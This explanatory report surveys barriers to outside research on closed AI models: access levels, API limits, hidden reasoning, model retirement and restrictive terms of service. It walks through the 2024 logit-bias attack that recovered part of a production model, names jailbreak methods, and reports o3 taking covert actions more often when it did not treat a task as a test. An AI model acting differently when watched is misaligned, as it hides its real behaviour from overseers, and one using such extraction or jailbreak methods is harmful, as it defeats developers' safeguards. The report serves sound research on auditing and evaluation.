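# Barriers to outside research on generative AI models, and which to remove first

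## What outside researchers need from a closed model, and who decides

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model, which is called an open-weight model. The developers of most of the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep those models' weights on their own servers. A model kept this way is called a closed model, and people outside the company can use it only through the developer's service, either in a product such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the model and receive its outputs.

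The developer of a closed model may add hidden instructions (a system prompt) to each request, screen requests and answers with filters, connect the model to a web search, and choose the rule for picking each next word. An outsider who sees a good or bad answer therefore cannot tell which component of the system produced it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem. The developer also decides when to change or retire the model, what to send back besides text, and who may hold an account. An outside researcher, meaning anyone who studies a model without working for its developer, has to work within those decisions, most of which the developer made with customers in mind.

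Developers have reasons for keeping control. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) list trade secrets and the privacy of personal data, and note that people have used even ordinary API access to reverse-engineer features of a model, extract its training data and train rival models on its outputs. Closed release also makes it harder to strip out the safeguards and misuse the model. All of these worries grow as access gets deeper.

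### Who studies closed models

Academics want findings that other people can check and that still hold next month. They therefore need a version of the model that doesn't change, some knowledge of the system around it, and often more than the text of its answers. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models, as companies now offer them, are unsuitable for most scientific work that evaluates, compares or explains models. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, lists everyday problems: rate limits, failed requests, and models that a provider reprices or discontinues before a researcher's paper comes out.

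Independent testers and journalists usually study the product as the public uses it. A single documented case can matter for this work because it proves that the harmful behaviour exists. The filters and hidden instructions that get in an academic's way are part of what this group is testing. Its members most need permission to probe the product without losing their accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, so much outside scrutiny happens at this level of access, whether or not it suits the question.

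An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model under an agreement with its developer or a government, often before release. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and want to know what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. They therefore ask for reduced-mitigation models, which have some or all of the safety training or filters removed. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some evaluators' staff now work inside developers' offices.

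Government institutes test models to inform policy. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such institutes can get deeper access than most outside researchers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters and details such as known vulnerabilities. But being a government institute does not guarantee this access. For a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found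 no record of the Kenyan institute running the models itself.

### What each level of access can answer

Researchers sort access into levels using terms from software testing, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues adapted to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to test whether a system treats two groups of people differently, which the developer's published documentation cannot settle. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every informative audit needs at least this much access, because it yields evidence about the particular system under audit. Deeper access may add little for this question. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps between two groups, then trained a second program, a probe, to estimate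 each gap. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap can be calculated from the outputs alone, because it is a difference between two averages of them.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words) or the raw chain of thought (the full text of its reasoning before an answer). Michaelov and colleagues give an example of a question that needs the scores. Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip, so she filled an old sweater with something else. A researcher wants to know whether the model rates "leaves", an odd but workable choice, above "water", which is impossible. The model's own answer will probably be some third word, which doesn't show how it ranks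 these two. The researcher could ask it which makes more sense, but that tests skill at answering questions about sentences, and a model has no direct access to its own probabilities. Anyone who wants to know how confident a model is in a medical diagnosis faces the same difficulty.

White-box access lets researchers inspect or change a model's weights or its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works). It is particularly useful for gathering evidence that something is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can collect examples in which it does not, but the next user may still get a different result. Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the activations to see whether it can tell a conservative user from a liberal one. If the activations do not contain that information, the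 model cannot act on it. A classifier that fails might just be weak, and the methods are still immature, but chat transcripts cannot provide this kind of evidence. The developer does not have to hand over the weights for white-box work, because an auditor can run the analysis on the developer's servers through a special API, or on site.

Some questions can't be answered by studying the model alone. For example, a model that scores well on an exam may have seen the answers in training. A researcher with access to the training data can check, but one who has only the weights may be unable to tell. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, data, internal test results and help from the developer's staff.

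Researchers draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count some views of activations as grey-box, and Charnock and colleagues put raw chain of thought under black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean the logs and prompts held by a company that deploys another firm's model. A statement that an evaluator "had grey-box access" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the evaluator received.

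Deeper access helps some studies more than others, and Goyal and colleagues have measured this most directly. In their second experiment, a developer cheated by reporting a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. A probe given only the final prediction scored 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, no better than a coin flip, and more queries did not help. Each of several deeper views then raised the score by 0.05 to 0.08. The third experiment tested lie detection on four open-weight language models. Access to one layer of activations raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. On kinds of lies the probe had not been trained on, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes made it worse. These are laboratory results, and the first two experiments used tiny classifiers. The method also requires someone who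 already has every level of access, so the third experiment used open-weight models.

### Access, information and time

An evaluator negotiates more than depth of access. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluations of dangerous capabilities along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including the one before.

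| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box queries before release, raw chain of thought, reduced-mitigation models, filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from training data, safeguards and their measured performance, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, further training on the evaluator's own data | Tool configurations, detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
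| AL3 | Activations and other internals, further training towards an objective that the evaluator sets | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In January 2026, the access given in practice could fall short of even the lowest standard. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues found no outside attempts at white-box evaluation of a closed model, though they thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They worked from public documents, so private arrangements may have been more generous.

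Charnock and colleagues think a developer can only partly make up for shallow access with something else. Log-probabilities give firmer results from fewer samples, which helps an evaluator who is short of time. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, is very hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. The lie-detection experiment gives weaker support for the same view. Detection scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and activations from one layer.

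### What researchers said they lacked in 2023

The complaint predates these taxonomies. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Company laboratories had produced 37 of the papers, 26 of which studied models that the researchers had internal access to. Of the 18 academic papers, ten used open models, five used an API and one had internal access. None of the 19 papers on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, used an API, and almost three quarters of them involved further training of a model.

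Seven interviewees, all mainly academics, said they chose projects according to the access they had. One said the lab might have pursued entire projects if it had not "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Several wanted to study abilities that appeared only in the largest models, which they could not open. Eight interviewees complained about missing information, and Bucknall and Trager found a published example of the damage. A researcher had attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had such training.

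People who evaluated models were better off because much of their work needed only queries. Still, running enough queries for a statistically sound result could cost more than a university group had. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a separate research API offering stable versions, output scores, further training, families of related models and better documentation. They accepted that the more sensitive kinds of access should go only to researchers who had earned more trust.

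Twelve interviews are a small sample, and the paper collection started from the output of five AI companies and organisations. Reports of projects that never happened are also hard to verify, but they are still the best evidence of abandoned studies, which don't produce papers that can be counted.

### When research falls below its potential

Research on closed models falls short of its potential when a barrier that someone could remove prevents a feasible, useful study or weakens its conclusion. The abandoned academic projects are examples of the first problem, and the mistaken explanation is an example of the second.

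Each condition excludes some barriers. In 2023 most work on the internals of models used small toy models, because the techniques were too immature and too expensive for the largest ones. A developer that kept its activations private was therefore blocking little research that anyone could have done. The fairness experiment would gain almost nothing from deeper access. Some limits are impossible to remove, since a finite number of queries can never prove that a model has no hidden flaw. Even a removable barrier may be worth keeping, because it may also protect users' data or keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

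There are six kinds of removable barriers. An interface may withhold something the study needs, such as log-probabilities or last year's version of the model. Contracts can also be a barrier, since terms of service may forbid the testing itself. Legal threats are a third barrier, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk these as well as the loss of access. Researchers also need resources, which include money, computing power and an institution's clearance. *After the Award* (2026) points out that without clearance, a researcher may be unable to use an account or credits already awarded. Release decisions determine who gets a new model and when. Finally, publication terms can give the developer a say in what an evaluator makes public after finishing the work.

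## The public API: hidden scores, hidden reasoning and models that change

Most outside researchers study a closed model through its public API, so they depend on what the developer chooses to return. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a security flaw let anyone with an ordinary account use log-probabilities to work out part of a closed model. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs that year to return less, and researchers who had been using log-probabilities for harmless purposes lost some of them too.

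### How the scores gave away a layer

A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer converts these numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and each token has its own fixed weights. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the open-weight LLaMA models, it has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

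Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of five words. Three prompts produce these scores:

| Word | Weights | Prompt A, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt C, hidden state (5, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| horse | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 5 |

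After prompt A, for example, "bird" scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. An outsider sees only the scores, not the weights or the hidden states. In every row, the score for C is twice the score for A minus the score for B. Any fourth prompt would also give a mixture of columns A and B, because two hidden numbers can produce only two independent columns. The outsider can therefore collect columns until every new one is a mixture of earlier ones, then count the independent columns. That count (the rank of the table) is the size of the hidden state.

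An outsider can also use the scores to work out how the words' weights relate to each other. The score for "fish" is always the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", so the weights for "fish" must be the sum of the weights for the other two. With enough columns, an outsider can recover these relationships for the whole last layer, but not the coordinates the developer used.

In a real model, rounding errors make every new column look slightly independent, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the size of the independent components. They tested this on six open-weight models, for which they could check the true number of dimensions. Five of the estimates were off by at most one. The estimate for the sixth, GPT-2 Small, was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

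No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. An attacker could add a large bonus to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five, then compare them with the token that would normally have come first. Subtracting the bonus gave the four tokens' true scores relative to that token. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they calculated that one full list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 requests.

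Carlini's team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, got OpenAI's permission to try the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
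| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues did publish an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Their raw reading was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they rounded it down because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the count.

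The attack stole only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it further and no immediate practical use for that layer. They were concerned because nobody had extracted exact information from a deployed language model before, and later attacks might build on this one.

### What researchers lost in March 2024

According to the blog post accompanying *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. The team warned the affected companies that December and gave them the customary 90 days to respond. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

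OpenAI kept both logit bias and log-probabilities but separated them. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user worked out that the bias still influenced which token the model produced but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, records that customers could now see the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five, which was an improvement for anyone interested only in the most likely tokens.

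The change affected researchers who wanted the score of a particular word. In the pillow example from Michaelov and colleagues, the question is whether a model rates "leaves" above "water" as stuffing for a sweater. Before the change, a researcher could add the same large bonus to both words and read both scores in one request, without altering the difference between them. Afterwards, the API showed no score for a word outside the top 20. The researcher could still ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but measuring a word with a probability of one in a million would take millions of requests. OpenAI had removed an easier method in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with a setting called echo. That combination had returned scores for text that the customer supplied.

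The change also weakened a way of checking up on the developer. All the score columns that a model can produce lie in a space determined by its last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues showed that this space works as a signature. An output from one saved training stage of a small open-weight model fitted that stage's signature but not those of the stages just before and after. If the scores for a prompt change while the signature stays the same, the developer has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained part of the model. A new signature points to full retraining. An outsider could therefore detect an unannounced update and tell roughly what kind it was. Finlayson and colleagues thought that this benefit outweighed the loss of secrecy, since knowing the size of a hidden state doesn't help a rival build a better model. They recommended that developers treat the leak as a feature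 and leave it open.

Separating the two settings made the attack more expensive but didn't stop it, because an attacker can still adjust the bias until the model selects a given token, then infer the token's score from the bias required. Carlini and colleagues put the increase in cost at about tenfold. For an older, slower workaround, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that one signature would cost $16,384 without log-probabilities and $512 with them. A competing company could pay either amount, but a university group that wanted to check every month whether a model had changed probably could not.

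### Why developers hide the reasoning

Customers who use a reasoning model usually see only a summary of its chain of thought. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage and user experience as reasons for hiding the full version. It also wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs such as attempts to manipulate the user. It thought this would work only if it left the reasoning untrained, and it did not want to show customers untrained reasoning. Anthropic and Google switched from showing full reasoning to showing summaries in 2025.

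The commercial concern is that a chain of thought shows rivals the steps behind an answer, which makes it better material for training a copy of the model than the answer alone. The safety concern is that a developer that published the reasoning would be under pressure to make it presentable, and training a model to write presentable reasoning could teach it to leave out the parts that a monitor most needs to see. The safety concern is a reason to keep raw reasoning out of a consumer product, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from researchers under an agreement, and developers already give raw reasoning to some chosen evaluators.

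An experiment with OpenAI's o3 model shows what outsiders cannot do without that access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. When o3 wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test, it might have behaved better for that reason, or the tasks that looked most like tests might have been ones on which it would have behaved well anyway. Counting transcripts cannot separate these explanations, so the researchers edited the reasoning and measured how often o3 then took a covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule.

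Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Together, these changes are good evidence that the remarks about testing affected the behaviour. An evaluator who had seen only the ordinary results would have been too optimistic about how o3 acts when it does not treat the situation as a test.

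The size of the effect is less certain. The two experiments started from different baseline rates, so they evidently used different sets of runs, and cutting or adding text can disturb a model's reasoning in other ways. The result also covers only one model. Still, the experiments required an interface that accepts altered reasoning and lets the model continue from it, which standard access does not provide.

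Even full access to a model's reasoning would not reveal every case in which it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while an analysis of its activations found signs of the same suspicion 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research therefore asks for access to activations as well as raw reasoning, and to versions of a model in which the developer has suppressed the suspicion. Its business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from this access, but Anthropic's figures support its point that reading the chain of thought misses cases.

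### What the API offers now

The present rules are much stricter than the restriction of March 2024. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company's guide for programmers, tells customers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever reasoning is switched on. They must also remove temperature and top-p, two settings that control how random the choice of each token is. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so researchers can neither get the scores nor use the settings with those models. They can still do both with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning switched off, a mode that many customers won't be using.

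The table below describes OpenAI's API in November 2026. The details of fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), versions and rate limits come from OpenAI's retirement list and its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Feature | What OpenAI offers |
| --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities | Only with reasoning off, so none from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Temperature and top-p | Same rule |
| Editing the model's reasoning | Not possible through standard access, according to Apollo Research |
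| Fine-tuning | None for GPT-6 Astra. For older models, closed to new customers since May 2026 and to everyone from 6 January 2027 |
| Fixed versions | GPT-6 Astra has only its general name, with no dated version |
| Rate limits for GPT-6 Astra | 500 to 15,000 requests a minute, depending on past spending |
| Approval checks | Separate application for specialised cybersecurity models |

OpenAI's ending of fine-tuning matters because much alignment research depends on it. As of May 2026, businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's, according to the software company Tessl (2026).

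OpenAI's guide does not explain why reasoning models return no log-probabilities. The 2024 attack cannot be the whole reason, because every version of it needed logit bias, which OpenAI had already made useless for reading scores. A better argument is that the scores mean less in a reasoning model. The model's chain of thought may make "yes" nearly certain before the model writes it, so the score describes only that chain of thought. Another run might reach "no" with equal confidence. To measure how confident the model is overall, a researcher has to run it many times and compare the answers, even if log-probabilities are available. However, this argument applies to questions about confidence, not to research on how the model processes language.

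### Papers that outlive their models

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3, the model in Apollo Research's experiment, on 11 December 2026. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Once a model is shut down, nobody can repeat an experiment on it through OpenAI's standard API.

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), Dong, Locatelli and colleagues measured how much research this affects. They collected all 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing, and used an open-weight model to extract the name of every model in each paper. In a manual check of 100 papers, the extraction was about 95% accurate. They then looked up the closed models' retirement dates on the developers' websites.

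Of these papers, 20,575 had used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of those. Of the 20,575 papers, 71.6% had used at least one model that its developer had retired, or announced it would retire, by June 2026. Customers can use a model until its shutdown date, so that figure overstates the immediate damage. In 34.3% of the papers, at least one model was already unavailable, but many of those papers had also used models that still ran. In 1,348 papers, or about 7%, every closed model from the three companies was unavailable, so none of the closed-model work could be repeated through an official API.

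These numbers will rise soon. GPT-4o alone appears in 6,502 of the papers. They are also minimum figures, because many authors wrote only "ChatGPT" or a similar product name without specifying a version. Only 14% of mentions of closed models identified an exact version.

Publication in medicine can be slow, and some models are retired before the papers about them come out. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. In 256 cases, the model had already been retired when the paper was published. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that cited it came out after that. If a reviewer asks for another experiment after a model is retired,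 the researchers can't run it.

A paper's findings can still be correct after its model is retired. Dong and colleagues measured only whether someone could run the experiment again, and a finding that also holds for newer models may not need the old one. Losing the model does the most harm when two studies disagree, or when a later researcher suspects an error and cannot check for it. It is hard to say how often that happens, but Dong and colleagues cite a study of software engineering research by Angermeir and colleagues, who set out to reproduce 18 papers that had used OpenAI's models and supplied their research materials. Only five were fit for the attempt, and the team could not fully reproduce any of them. Retired models were one of several causes.

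### Changes under an unchanged name

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI intends this for some names, such as "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company replaced the model behind that name at least twice in the summer of 2026, according to its *Changelog*. A careful researcher would avoid that name, but the change to GPT-5.4 was less obvious. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in the component that reads images for GPT-5.4 and told customers that some results might improve. Anyone who tested the model on images in early March and again in April therefore tested two different systems under one name.

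OpenAI announced that change, and a researcher who read the log could have allowed for it. Finlayson's signatures were meant to catch unannounced changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change. They want audit reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and to expire when those conditions fail, with automatic monitoring of the API in between.

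Many researchers use a model through a cloud company, or through a service that passes requests on to many models, rather than through its developer. Dong and colleagues point out that the model's version and default settings can differ between these routes. Some services have supplied a different model from the one they advertised. None of the major conferences' checklists includes a question about which route authors used.

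Smaller faults in the interface waste time and can bias a comparison. Models in the GPT-5 family have differed in how much they reason by default. In the forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user complained that for this reason GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting in a request that GPT-5.5 rejected. A researcher who leaves out the reasoning setting gets no error message and may compare a model that reasons with one that does not. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, users tested the API themselves to build a table of which settings each model accepts.

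Developers use small classifiers to block requests that seem to involve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Dong and colleagues note that these safety filters can also block legitimate science.

Rate limits matter less than they once did for ordinary studies. A new paying customer may send GPT-6 Astra 500 requests a minute, which is enough to finish a test of 10,000 questions in 20 minutes if the answers are short. The limits can still slow measurement on the scale of Carlini's. Finding the size of gpt-3.5-turbo required up to 40 million requests, which would take 55 days at 500 a minute, though a customer in the highest spending tier could finish in two.

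### Remedies and what they would cost

Log-probabilities are probably the easiest of these losses to repair. Bucknall and Trager's proposal for a separate research API would work well here, because most linguistic studies need the scores of a few chosen words, while the attack needs thousands of scores per prompt. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of scores anyone could read for one prompt. They saw this as seriously flawed because an attacker could spread the requests over many accounts, and the developer could catch this only by pooling records of everyone's queries, with some loss of privacy. Verified research accounts would remove much of that difficulty, since few attackers could obtain many of them. The developer would still have to pay for verification and decide who counts as a researcher.

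Raw reasoning is harder to share. A leak or a stolen researcher account would expose material that rivals want. An interface that accepts edited reasoning is also a safety risk, because a user could write into it that the model has already decided to comply with a dangerous request. Apollo Research suggests that evaluators work with raw reasoning in isolated environments protected by the developer, but says the technical details still need working out. This could serve a few evaluators within a year or two, but not the much larger number of academics who want to read how a model reached its answer.

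The main obstacle to keeping retired models available is the cost of running them. Anthropic said in a 2025 statement that this cost grows with the number of models it serves. In the same statement, it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap by comparison because it occupies no processors. A developer could load an old model for a week every few months and run the requests that researchers had queued. That would be too slow for customers but adequate for most attempts to check a published result.

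Continued access is already possible for those who can pay. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to reserve dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and directs them to its sales team. Microsoft says fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop running on its cloud on 31 March 2027, more than two months after OpenAI's own shutdown. Retirement is therefore a business decision, at least in the short run. Longer notice would also help. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, yet it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

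Researchers can do part of the work themselves. Dong and colleagues propose that every paper state the exact version of the model, how the authors accessed it, its retirement date, and the number and cost of requests. Authors would also state their plan for when the model is retired, which could be to publish all its outputs, repeat the main experiment on a named open-weight model, or acknowledge that exact repetition will be impossible. Published outputs let others check the analysis for mistakes, but not try new prompts on the original model. An open-weight substitute allows new prompts, though it may behave differently from the original. Both options require little from the authors and need no one's permission, so they are worth doing whatever the developers decide.

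## Terms of service and the proposal for a research safe harbour

Even if an API returns everything a study needs, the developer's rules may forbid the study. Everyone who opens an account accepts the terms of service and a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Developers write these rules to stop fraudsters, harassers and people trying to build weapons, but a safety tester often has to behave like one of those people to see whether the model complies.

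A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will write a phishing email has to ask it for one. If the model refuses, the researcher rewords the request, hides it in a story or translates it into a language in which the safeguards are weaker. A method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Both asking for the email and looking for a jailbreak violate the usage policy.

### Rules written for abusers

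Anthropic, OpenAI and Google word their prohibitions similarly. The quotations below come from Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (as of November 2026) and *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (April 2025 version).

| Developer | Getting past safeguards | Reverse engineering | Competing models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
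| Anthropic | No "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" without prior authorisation | Customers may not "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" | No use to "develop any products or services that compete with our Services" |
| OpenAI | Customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No attempt to "discover the source code or underlying components" | Customers may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
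| Google | No attempt to bypass the safety features | No attempt to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component" | No use to "develop models that compete with the Services" |

Carlini's team recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models with the company's permission. Without that permission, the team would have broken the rule against reverse engineering. OpenAI also bans "model extraction or stealing attacks" in its *Business Terms*, which govern the API.

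The rules on competing models affect anyone who trains one model on another's answers. Suppose a researcher trains a small open-weight model on Claude's answers to see whether it picks up Claude's faults. Even if the new model competes with nothing, the researcher needs permission, because Anthropic also bars customers from training any AI model on its outputs without authorisation. OpenAI lets business customers train models on its outputs under certain conditions if the models mainly sort or classify data.

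Journalists and independent testers mostly study the public product rather than the API. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT's users to extract outputs automatically, and Anthropic bars bots and scripts from its consumer service unless it has explicitly allowed them, so a tester who wants a thousand answers from either product may have to enter each question by hand. Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". That clause was probably written with other conduct in mind, but its wording could cover publishing a critical finding.

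Developers enforce these rules partly with automated filters, which check the text of a request and the history of an account. A researcher's request for a phishing email can match a fraudster's word for word. The researcher's account may look more suspicious than the fraudster's, because a careful test involves hundreds of variations on the same forbidden request. Anthropic tells customers that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they broke the rules, but it may suspend an account on suspicion. It also forbids opening another account to get around a ban, so a suspension can end a researcher's harmless projects along with the risky one.

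### Seven companies in March 2024

Less than two years after generative AI systems became available to ordinary users, 23 researchers called for a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. The paper compared how seven companies treated outside testing of their main models, scoring each company on eight points. Four concerned access and rewards: a public API, access beyond final outputs, a programme for researchers, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The other four were legal protection, openness about enforcement, reasons for enforcement decisions, and appeals.

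| Company and model | Access beyond final outputs | Legal protection for testers | Explained its enforcement | Gave reasons | Offered appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Scores for the top five tokens | Security research and, from January 2024, some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None | None | No | Some | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | None | Security research, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
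| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | None | No | Some | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Downloadable weights | Security and privacy research, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | None | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | None | Permission for adversarial tests, with no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |

None of the seven companies fully protected research into harmful outputs. OpenAI came closest, having widened its protections in response to an early draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so researchers could not know in advance whether they would be protected.

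Longpre and colleagues thought that most outside testing at the time concentrated on Llama 2 and OpenAI's models. Researchers could run Llama 2 on their own machines, without an account that could be suspended. OpenAI's models were capable, widely used and available through an API, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. If that impression was right, the other closed models got less scrutiny for reasons unrelated to how risky they were.

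### Suspensions and the fear of them

The same researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They gave no total and withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity. They described one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper. Southen and Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

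This is good evidence that a company shut out someone whose testing had public value. The company's reason is less clear. A filter may have caught the prompts, or someone at Midjourney may have objected to the findings. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues saw this warning as a way to deter copyright research. The clause is about infringement, but it could cover a researcher who deliberately prompts the model to copy a still from a film.

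The evidence of fear is weaker because it comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who waited for someone else to try a kind of test first, who studied text because offensive images seemed riskier, or who shared findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some people worried about their chances of getting a job at the companies they tested. The paper acknowledges that its sample leaves out anyone who gave up on safety research altogether. That omission could hide the most serious deterrence. But people campaigning for protection may also be more worried than their colleagues, and the paper has no survey to show how common these fears are.

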